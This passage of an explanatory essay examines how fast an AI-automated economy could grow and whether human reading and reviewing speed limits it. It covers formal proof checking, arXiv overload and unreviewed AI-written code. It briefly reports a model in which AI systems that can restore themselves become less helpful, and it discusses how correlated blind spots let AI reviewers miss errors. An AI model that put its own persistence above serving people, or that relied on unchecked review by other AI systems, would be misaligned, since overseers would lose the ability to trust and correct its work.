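The estimates agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's 2021 report and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's, and Binder works for its successor, Coefficient Giving. All of the estimates also assume that machines can already do every necessary job, so their agreement is evidence about how fast an automated economy could grow but not about how soon anyone will build one.

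It would also start small. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models a self-reproducing machine sector that investors in today's economy seed with a steady flow of money. If the sector grows at the rate g, investors add a fraction i of today's yearly output, and the sector needs capital worth k years of its output, then it matches the rest of the economy after

ln(1 + gk/i)/g years

With g at 59%, k at 2 and i at 10%, that takes 4.3 years. If investors put in only half as much, it takes 5.4 years. Investors' caution would therefore delay the change by about a year without lowering the eventual growth rate.

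Some tasks may resist automation, but Binder expects displaced workers to move into them. If one task in twenty still needs people, production can then grow twentyfold before labour runs short, which takes about five years at 59% a year. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This is speculative, but even if they have not, the shortage of workers would limit output only after several years of explosive growth.

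Davidson and Hadshar think growth would later get much faster. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries as production expanded, they expect robot growth rates to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the formula reaches infinity in 4.3 years. To set a limit on the speed, they compare machines with animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines as capable as animals might do the same. But robots need chip factories and animals don't, and extending a cost trend over a billionfold increase in production is very speculative. Today's methods would be enough for robots to double in a year or two, but nobody knows how to make machines that could double in days.

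Explosive growth could end once people have all the goods they want, but this limit is unlikely to prevent it from starting. In the discussion below Binder's calculation, one reader asks who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumers could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend on new wants, military competition or projects with no obvious end, such as settling space.

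### Many machine generations in one human generation

Machine workers would also change faster than people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count each cycle of training and using an AI system as one generation. A cycle lasts from three months to a year, so 25 to 120 of them fit into a human generation of 25 to 30 years. If each cycle improved the systems by 10%, they would be about 11 times better after 25 cycles and 90,000 times better after 120.

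That illustration goes beyond the paper, which assumes the number of cycles and doesn't predict economic growth. Lo and Zhao ask whether natural selection would favour AI systems that benefit people. In their model, systems of one family share software and equipment, so a single failure can hit them all. People then help restore systems, preferring those that have served them. Serving people uses resources that a system could have used to multiply, but it makes people more likely to restore that system after a failure.

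If people always recognise the helpful systems and no system can restore itself, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is p/c, where p is the chance of a failure in each cycle and c is the fraction of its resources that a helpful system gives up. If p is 2% and c is 10%, the share is 20%. As systems get better at restoring themselves, the share falls until it reaches zero.

The model also describes a human limit that lasts only as long as machines need people to repair them. During that time, a fixed number of people must maintain more and more machines, and a shrinking population limits how many machines can be kept running. Once machines can do their own repairs, their number no longer depends on the size of the human population. The amount of human upkeep that data centres, power stations and robots still need is therefore a better guide to this limit than the speed of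 the training cycle.

### How much research machines already do

Automation has gone much further in software than in factories. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Skilled AI workers can already be copied on demand. Lo and Zhao cite the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A university could not train that many mathematicians for one problem and release them afterwards.

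Test results that MacAskill and Moorhouse collected in 2025 already showed AI doing short pieces of research. The best systems matched experts' scores on machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. The length of task that leading models could usually complete, measured by how long a person takes, was doubling about every seven months. But the test problems were well defined and gave quick feedback, while researchers must choose what to work on and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

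Automating even a large share of a laboratory's research would speed it up only modestly at first. If machines took over a quarter of the work and did it instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the research as a whole would run only 1.33 times as fast. How quickly machines take over the work matters more. If they took over that quarter in six months, the share left to people would be shrinking by about 58% a year, while explosive growth at an elasticity of 0.3 requires the set of human tasks across the whole economy to shrink by about 21% a year. But Davidson and Hadshar expect AI research to be among the easier kinds of work to automate, so one laboratory's pace would be a poor guide to the economy's.

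Evidence from physical work is much more limited. Binder points to robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He also says that current AI is not close to AGI and that attempts to automate his own job have failed.

### Chips, power, buildings and experiments

A machine workforce would still face delays, starting with chips, which limit the number of copied workers. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that once people are no longer essential, output growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. They assume that energy, power grids and cooling don't limit growth. One of Binder's readers thinks that money alone may not speed up production of the most advanced chips, because the process is complex and has long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital that growth requires,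 but says he hasn't studied the question in detail.

Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment, so it can't grow as suddenly as robot production, which starts from almost nothing. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Fuel limits growth more than ores do. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would double in closer to two years than one.

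Most factories take one or two years to build. Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days, and robots working day and night might need three to six months. Some equipment and space in today's factories exist only for the workers, and *The AI industrial explosion part 3* finds that production without people would need less capital and fewer services, such as lunches, offices and payroll systems.

These limits are physical, so they would hold even if no person took part, and raising more children or reading faster would not lift them. People can add delays, for example by taking years to grant a permit for a power station, but even without those delays, it would still take months for concrete to set and crews to install turbines.

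AI could speed up only part of experimental work. A particle accelerator takes the same time to build and run no matter who designs it, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while medicine lagged. They also expect AI to reuse old data, simulate what it can and design each experiment far more carefully, so that researchers would learn more from the same number of experiments. But the average is a poor guide to overall progress if the fast fields need something that the slow ones supply, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link models.

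Drug trials depend on human biology. If a treatment is meant to prevent a disease over ten years, researchers may have to follow patients for ten years to see whether it works, however quickly AI designed it. That could hold back medicine for a long time, but people can build chip factories and power stations without waiting for the results.

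## How fast people can take in information

While people still choose the projects, direct the research or approve the designs, they need time to learn about what they are deciding. Nobody has found a way to read or listen much faster than people did a century ago. This limit does not affect how long chip factories and power stations take to build.

### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, and picking one of 1,024 takes ten. An event with probability p carries −log₂p bits, so predictable events carry very little. The average over all possible events is the entropy:

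H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits per toss, because the result is easy to predict.

To turn this into a rate for human behaviour, researchers must decide which differences between actions count. A typist may hit a key after 91 or 92 milliseconds, and an observer who treated those as different actions could make the rate almost as high as they liked. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, solve this by giving the person a task. Only differences that change the result count, so the information in an action is

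I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where A is the action and C is everything that determines the right action. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains when an observer already knows the right action, which means errors and irrelevant variation. For a perfect performance it is zero.

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the same typing speed would produce 48 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

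### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister collected measurements of this kind from almost a century of experiments and competitions.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube (record solve) | 11.8 |
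| Listening to English narration | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

Blindfolded Rubik's Cube solving separates taking in information from acting on it. The competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one requires taking in about 65 bits. The record holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and slightly longer solving it. If slow hands were the main limit, looking should have taken far less time than solving.

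Zheng and Meister summarize this as "about 10 bits per second", although their own figures run from 5 to 50. They consider many of these figures accurate only to within a factor of two, and at least one seems to contain a mistake. They put expert Tetris at 7 bits per second, but choosing among 36 equally likely placements for a piece carries 5.2 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second, which gives an upper limit of 16 to 21 bits per second. This imprecision hardly affects their argument, which is about a far bigger gap.

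A single light-detecting cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion, roughly 100 million times the 10 bits per second of human behaviour. The ratio depends heavily on where one measures. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, because the retina has already compressed the image. *Vision* (2025) compares 40 bits of recognised visual information per second with about a megabyte per second leaving the retina, a ratio of 200,000. By any of these measures, the eyes deliver far more information than a person uses, so sharper eyes or bigger screens would do little to speed up understanding.

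### Why the figures differ

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speech carries an average of 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5. They recorded 170 adults, ten for each of 17 languages, reading aloud the same 15 short texts in translation. They counted syllables per second, then used large collections of writing to estimate how many bits a syllable carries in each language, which ranged from 4.8 in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, so the number of bits per second is similar across the languages.

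The estimate of 39 bits per second is based on predicting each syllable from only the preceding syllable of the same word, but listeners use much more context. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, had a language model predict each word of recorded English conversations from more than half a minute of earlier speech. "Protein", for example, is a rare word, but it is not very surprising after a remark about eating more fish. By this measure, conversation carries about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. Bergey and DeDeo attribute the drop from 39 to context, though their material also differed, since people use more filler when chatting than when reading a prepared text. They present 13 as an average for casual talk, not a limit on speech.

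So 39 describes the stream of sounds, and 13 is closer to what an attentive listener learns from it.

The reading figure of 28–45 bits per second has a similar problem. Zheng and Meister calculated it from eye movements, assuming that a reader takes in seven to nine new letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds. The top of that range is about 540 words a minute, which very few people manage. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people fall between 175 and 300. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits per second, so reading is closer to typing and listening than the table suggests.

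Textbooks used to give reading speed as 300 words a minute, a figure Brysbaert traces partly to short tests on easy texts. Reading to learn may be slower still. Carver, another reading researcher, put it at 200 words a minute for someone preparing for a multiple-choice test and 138 for someone memorising the text. Carver thought of these as separate gears, but Brysbaert finds no evidence for distinct gears beyond the difference between reading a text and scanning it for a word.

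Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains one of the methods. Experimenters showed people text, pictures or music and tested them minutes to days later, often with multiple-choice questions that could detect even a vague memory. A group that had never seen the material took the same test to show how many answers people could guess. The difference between the groups' scores, divided by the study time, came to about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Merkle warns that the lifetime total is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

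Limited storage doesn't seem to be the reason people take in only about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's connections could hold up to 50 terabytes, while a person who took in information at that rate for a hundred years, without sleeping, would collect less than 4 gigabytes.

All of these figures leave out the unconscious control of the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, although he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* estimates 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints, ten possible positions for each (3.32 bits) and ten readings a second. This overstates the information involved, because joints move together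 and a knee is rarely far from where it was a tenth of a second ago. Paradromics sells brain implants and has a commercial interest in a high figure. Someone learning chemistry needs very little of this capacity.

### A working life of reading

At 238 words a minute, a person reads 14,280 words an hour. Someone who read for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, would read about 26 million words a year, or roughly 290 books of 90,000 words. Over a forty-year career, they would read about a billion words, or 11,700 books. Few jobs leave so much time for reading. At two hours a day, the totals fall to 73 books a year and 2,900 in a career.

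A full-time reader would remember much less than they read. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, they would retain about 13 million bits (1.7 megabytes) of the roughly 130 million they read in a year. A faster reader who remembered no more would gain little from the extra speed.

These totals are much more than one decision requires, but small compared with what a fast-growing economy might write down. In a takeoff that lasted 100 hours, someone who never slept could read 1.4 million words, or about 16 books. In a slower takeoff, readers would fall behind over years. If the writing in a field grew at a continuous rate of 30% a year, someone who could read all of it today could read only half of it after 2.3 years and a twentieth after ten.

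### The burden of knowledge

Researchers need to learn what is already known in their field before they can add to it. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2008), argues that each generation of inventors has more to learn than the one before. (He is not the Jones whose formula links growth to the number of researchers.) Inventors can study for longer, or they can master a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Either way, each inventor can do less alone, teams become more important, and growth suffers.

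In an earlier version of the paper, Benjamin Jones (2005) derived six predictions from this model and found that records of individual inventors were consistent with all six. The model also fits two trends that other researchers had noticed, longer doctorates and more collaboration between academics. But those trends could have other causes. Doctorates may be getting longer because academic jobs are scarce, and cheap travel and email make it easier to work together.

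If longer training delays the start of a research career from 25 to 30, someone who retires at 65 loses five of forty productive years, or one eighth. But American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any rise in productivity growth. If shorter careers were the whole explanation, the productive part of a career would have had to shrink from forty years to less than two. Most of the decline in research productivity must therefore come from narrower expertise, the drawbacks of teamwork, or something unrelated to learning.

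Teamwork can take a lot of time because people have to explain things to one another at the speed of speech. A team of 5 has 10 pairs of members, and a team of 20 has 190. If every pair needed to talk for an hour a week, each member of the larger team would spend 19 hours a week talking. Real teams avoid this with leaders and written plans, which work well only when the parts of a project are fairly separate.

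The Effective Altruism Forum post *against the burden of knowledge* disputes that the same growth now takes more research effort because learning has become harder. New ideas might instead meet more obstacles on the way to becoming products and buildings, or scientific institutions might waste the extra money. American firms now get more patents per dollar of research but grow less from each patent, a finding that supports this view. If inventors were spending ever more time catching up on existing knowledge, patents per dollar should have fallen, unless the typical patent is now a smaller advance.

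However large the burden of knowledge has been so far, it would become much heavier in a takeoff that relied on human researchers. Suppose a specialist needs five years of study to master a certain share of a field, and knowledge in the field grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Mastering the same share would take ten years for someone starting 2.3 years later, and twenty for someone starting 2.3 years after that. Nobody would study for that long, so specialists would master smaller and smaller shares and work in larger teams. Copied programs avoid most of this problem because only the original needs training, which makes machine research more attractive.

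### From slow learning to slow progress

People take in information about as fast as they did when the world economy hardly grew at all. Hanson made a similar point in 1998 about the speed of brains. This rate would limit growth only if every extra unit of output needed a fixed amount of human attention.

The speed at which one person can read may not limit a takeoff much, because people learn in parallel. A thousand specialists can together read 26 billion words a year. This doesn't help when a single person must understand the whole, as when a judge decides a complicated case, but few steps in production require that.

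A few bits can also control a great deal. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a skilled solver turning one face of a Rubik's cube. Deciding on the turn takes a few bits, and the solver then grips, moves and corrects by touch without making further choices. A short sentence also relies on what the speaker and listener already share. Someone who picks one of a thousand designs prepared by a machine conveys only about ten bits.

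Choosing between options takes longer than the number of bits in the choice suggests, because the person has to understand the options first. Suppose machines work for an hour, write a report of 30,000 words and can't continue until a manager has read it. Reading it takes just over two hours, so a full cycle takes about three. If the machines add a summary of 1,000 words and the manager reads only that, the reading takes four minutes and the cycle takes 64. The work now runs almost three times as fast, although the manager reads no faster. But if the machines later need only one minute instead of an hour, the cycle takes about five minutes, four of them spent reading. Summaries can save a lot of time, but the manager must either trust them or find some way to check them.

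Better concepts compress knowledge more thoroughly than summaries do. A student who learns Newton's laws can work out the motions of many planets instead of memorising a table for each. This eases the burden of knowledge, because part of what one generation struggled to collect fits into a page or two for the next. It is hard to say how much of modern research will compress in this way, since much of biology seems to consist of particulars.

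People use tools without understanding how they work. A driver needs to know what the pedals do, but not how the engine burns fuel. Most people who use spreadsheet software could not write it. If each new invention came with controls as simple as the old one's, technology could become far more complicated while its users had to learn very little. They would have to learn more if new inventions changed what they had to do every few months, which is a problem of adoption as much as of learning.

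The slow rate at which people take in information matters most where one person must absorb something long and unfamiliar before anyone else can continue. Even there, the people in charge have a reason to remove that person from the process. Zheng and Meister point out that roads and junctions suit drivers who process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, they expect that engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and that people would then be wise to stay off them.

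### Better teaching and faster brains

If human learning does slow a takeoff, people could try to speed it up. The oldest idea, training the eyes to move faster, has achieved little. Brysbaert cites a review that explains why reading more than 1,000 words a minute is impossible without a severe loss of understanding, and Zheng and Meister note that comprehension already suffers at 700. In 1959 the reading researcher Guy Buswell was confident that colleges could raise reading speeds by 100 to 300 words a minute without such a loss. But on one difficult reading test, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978.

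Language comprehension, rather than eye movement, may limit how fast people read. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared silent reading with listening to speech at various speeds, and found that people's reading rate was very similar to the rate at which they listened most efficiently.

An AI tutor could help a student learn more from each hour by choosing what to explain next and noticing what the student has misunderstood. There seems to be room for improvement, since people retain perhaps a tenth of the bits they read, although much of the rest isn't worth keeping. The effect on growth is easier to bound. If tutoring halved the study time of a researcher who now studies from 18 to 28 and works until 65, their career would lengthen from 37 years to 42. That is like having 14% more researchers, which would eventually raise productivity by about 4% under the economy-wide values used earlier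 (λ = 1 and β = 3). Tutoring might matter more for people who lose their jobs to machines. If an office worker could retrain as an electrician in one year instead of two, the economy would benefit from the move a year sooner.

A similar calculation applies to drugs and other direct improvements to the brain. A treatment that took an average reader to the top of Brysbaert's normal range, 300 words a minute, would make them 26% faster. A much stronger treatment that made every researcher twice as productive would, by the same formula, eventually raise productivity by 26%. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 30% a year grows by that much in about nine months. Genetic changes made before birth would also take about twenty years to start affecting the workforce.

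### Connecting brains to computers

The boldest proposal is to bypass the senses and the hands with a brain–computer interface (BCI), which records signals from the brain and translates them into text or movement. Some BCIs can also stimulate the brain. Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink partly because he thought typing was too slow for people to keep up with AI, which he called a "bandwidth problem".

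So far, brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have been slower than fingers. Zheng and Meister report that an implant described in 2021 turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. A 2023 speech implant reached 62 words a minute, about 5 bits per second and half the speed of a good typist. These speeds are a huge gain for someone who can't move or speak, but some BCIs are much slower than a mouse for people who can use one. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for the Brainfingers device and 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse.

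Engineers can make brain implants faster, but Zheng and Meister think the improvement will stop at around the rate of ordinary speech, because thought itself is slow. People follow one conversation at a party and ignore the others, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait. If people think at 10 bits per second, an implant has nothing to transmit beyond what speech can carry, and Musk "could just use a telephone". On this view, the feeling of having a much richer inner life than one can express is an illusion. A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, and so feels as if they were thinking them all.

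This argument is weakened by its reliance on measurements of people using their ordinary bodies. Jiang notes that nobody has measured the inner stream of plans and meanings directly, so it could be faster than people's measured output. The blindfolded cubers took about as long to look at the cube as to solve it, which makes a much faster stream less likely, but they too had to hold what they saw in memory. Nobody knows why thinking is so slow, either. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that the brain has too few neurons for more than one train of thought, and they find no convincing alternative explanation. While the cause is unknown, it is hard to rule out a technology that could remove the bottleneck.

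Jiang nevertheless expects diminishing returns, even with a perfect recording, because the person would still have to select and confirm the words they mean. A brain also contains words they are about to say, words they have just read and words they have decided to keep to themselves. More electrodes give the computer more candidates, but the person still has to choose among them. Prediction helps at first, because a good guess needs only a quick confirmation, but there is a limit to how fast people can confirm guesses.

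Even an unlimited output channel would save people only the time they spend on output. If a researcher spends a fifth of the day typing, typing instantly would let them finish the day's work 1.25 times as fast.

Taking information in faster would be more valuable, since it could shorten the years of training that the burden of knowledge requires. Jiang argues that nobody will be able to copy a physical skill from one brain to another like a file. A pianist's skill depends on the size and strength of their hands and on years of correcting mistakes by ear, so the same pattern of brain activity would not fit another body. Stimulation might still help the learner's brain change faster during practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts and concepts into memory, the kind of learning researchers need most.

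## When results arrive faster than people can check them

If people can't read much faster than they do now, machines that do research quickly will create a growing backlog of work that nobody has read. This began to happen in 2026, most visibly in mathematics. The backlog may slow later research, or research may continue while people understand less and less of it.

### A release of 722 manuscripts

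On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the published results fill 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro.

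At three hours each, 372 results take about 1,100 hours of computing. The problems are separate, so a company with enough chips could run them all in an afternoon. Checking the proofs is slower. If a specialist needed a working week for the main proof in each group, the job would take about eight person-years. In principle, 372 specialists working in parallel could finish in a week, but only a few people may know a given area of mathematics well enough to judge a proof in it, and they have their own work to do.

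Readers found mistakes almost at once. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others to repair or clarify them. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, and further reading may well turn up more problems. About 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer could check, while the rest depended on human readers.

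The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested treating the release like a notebook of results by a mathematician who has died, according to The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. Nobody can ask that mathematician what a step means, and living authors may not be able to explain one either if a machine did the work. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. One respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper before continuing a project but couldn't make sense of its main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could explain the theorem clearly, and the project had made no progress for weeks.

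In that case, slow reading clearly held up research. Other respondents had the opposite experience. One could understand papers much faster because AI answered questions that would once have waited for a meeting with a supervisor. Another could prove in an hour small intermediate results that used to take days. The survey can't show which effect is larger, but respondents of all opinions about AI worried about the strain on reviewing.

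The number of people able to check proofs may also fall. In the survey, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had dropped over the previous couple of months, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that 9% said it had risen. Brandenberger et al. reached respondents through colleagues and group chats, so the sample was not random. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release.

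### Checking a proof that nobody can read

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms and earlier steps. For years this saved mathematicians little time, because a person had to write the code. In Spektrum's 2025 German article *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks to formalise. When Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked for a computer check of a difficult proof in 2020, the answer took half a year. AI models can now write the code.

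On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model, Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls too much for any human to digest. At an assumed ten seconds a line, one person would need about 26 years of full-time work to read it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that two independent checking programs accepted the proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three minutes.

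Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in Alpöge's proof the day after the announcement. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, but they were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The comparison is a little unfair because Masullo hadn't finished writing, but Alpöge's proof was much quicker to check even though it was far longer.

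By Amdahl's law, if checking a proof always took a day and everything else became instant, proofs that now take six weeks could arrive about forty times as fast. The quickest checker needed only three minutes, so checking could take less than a day.

Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, and researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations short enough for specialists to follow. A referee who reads an ordinary proof comes to understand it while checking it. Here the check took a day, but people may need months or years to understand the proof.

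If a computer verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could use the result before anyone had read the proof. Number theorists have already proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis is true, and those theorems would hold unconditionally as soon as the check succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, would take longer because it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. These requirements would delay the prize, but mathematicians could build on the theorem in the meantime.

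### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker's kernel can establish that the code proves a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes greater than 2, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. A mistake in a definition can make an impressive-looking theorem just as empty, so someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and every definition it relies on.

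This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal version that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted carefully, according to their communities' joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that version. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also looked for hidden assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

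Statements are much shorter than proofs, so vetting them is manageable. If OpenAI's 372 main results all had formal proofs and a specialist could vet each statement in an hour, one person could finish in about nine weeks instead of eight years. Results that need new definitions would take longer, because nobody has vetted those definitions yet.

People also have to trust the checker. Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written other versions of its kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several languages. Lean (2026) describes a public site where anyone can submit another version. If one version accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. A kernel can check only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is new or interesting.

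### More papers than moderators can handle

Most research can't go through a proof checker, and the number of papers in those areas is also growing quickly. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv before peer review, after volunteer moderators have looked them over. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's submissions for September in 2016, 2024 and 2026, and a Polish report, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, gives the figure for 2025.

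| September | Submissions | Average year-on-year growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

Knowledge has probably grown much more slowly than the number of papers. The latest growth rate in papers would count as explosive if it were economic growth, but Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who split one study into several articles.

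Researchers could read all of September's papers if each paper's author read one other paper and no two chose the same one. At an assumed 10,000 words each, the papers contain about 404 million words. Reading them once at the average speed of 238 words a minute would take about 28,000 hours, which is 15 years of full-time work for one person but only 42 minutes per paper.

Judging a paper takes longer than reading it. Even at 20 hours per paper, reviewing September's papers would occupy about 5,300 full-time reviewers, and the world has somewhat under 10 million full-time researchers. If submissions kept growing by 51% a year for ten years, reviewing them would take about 330,000 people, or a little over 3% of today's researchers.

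Besides reading speed, arXiv was limited by its reliance on volunteers, whose number doesn't rise automatically with the number of papers. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the site improves its moderation.

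Despite the cap, submissions rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap of two papers affects only people who would have submitted more than two, and about 21,000 people submitting two each would reach October's total.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on volunteers' time rather than on how much science people do. That is a fair description of arXiv, but authors can publish elsewhere. OpenAI put its manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a new site called Hexagon collects AI-generated papers that still need checking. Readers of these sites don't get arXiv's sorting, and sorting is becoming more important. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that nobody can look through each day's new papers without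 AI tools to pick out the most valuable ones.

### Code that engineers haven't read

People can run a program before anyone has read it. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Over the third quarter, the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

Suppose that in 2024 the engineers spent a fifth of their time reading one another's code. If they now did nothing else, they could read five times as much as before. To cover 45 times as much, they would have to read nine times as fast or leave eight-ninths of it unread. The figures measure the amount of code, not the number of useful features, how many faults got through, or how long changes waited for approval. Still, the company evidently let its output grow beyond what its engineers could read as carefully as before. One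 mathematician in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues described the same problem on a small scale. The mathematician said AI had made their coding dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, but had also added a lot of useless code that they couldn't review, and that the feeling of losing control was sometimes depressing.

Automated tests replace some of the reading. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If a program fails in one case out of a thousand, it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests, so a program that passes them all probably fails less often than that. A computer can often run that many tests in minutes. People still have to decide what the right answers are and make sure the tests resemble real use. Another survey respondent complained that AI could spot a syntax error in some code but missed that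 the code was calculating the wrong thing.

Where a precise standard exists, a proof checker can cover every case instead of a sample. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean, and a machine checked that each translation was correct. The models completed 97% alone. People solved six very hard ones in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people working alone would have needed 2.75 person-years, nearly all of it for verification. But translation has an unusually clear standard, because the result must mean the same as the original. Before a checker can verify a hospital's booking system, somebody has to write down what the program should do.

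AI models can also review one another's work. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. But models trained on similar data probably share some blind spots. If half the errors each reviewer misses are ones that every model would miss, at least 10% of all errors get through, no matter how many reviewers a company adds. People have to measure how often the reviewers fail together, for instance by planting known errors, and read a sample of the work themselves.

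A firm can also act on work that nobody has fully checked. If an unread design has a 1% chance of a flaw that would cost $1 million, even a perfect check is worthwhile only if it costs no more than $10,000, including the money lost by waiting. Faster machines raise the cost of waiting, but a dam or a new drug could do so much harm that a long check may still be worthwhile. Someone has to estimate that harm and keep a way to reverse the decision if the work turns out to be wrong.

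### Whether it counts as progress if nobody understands it

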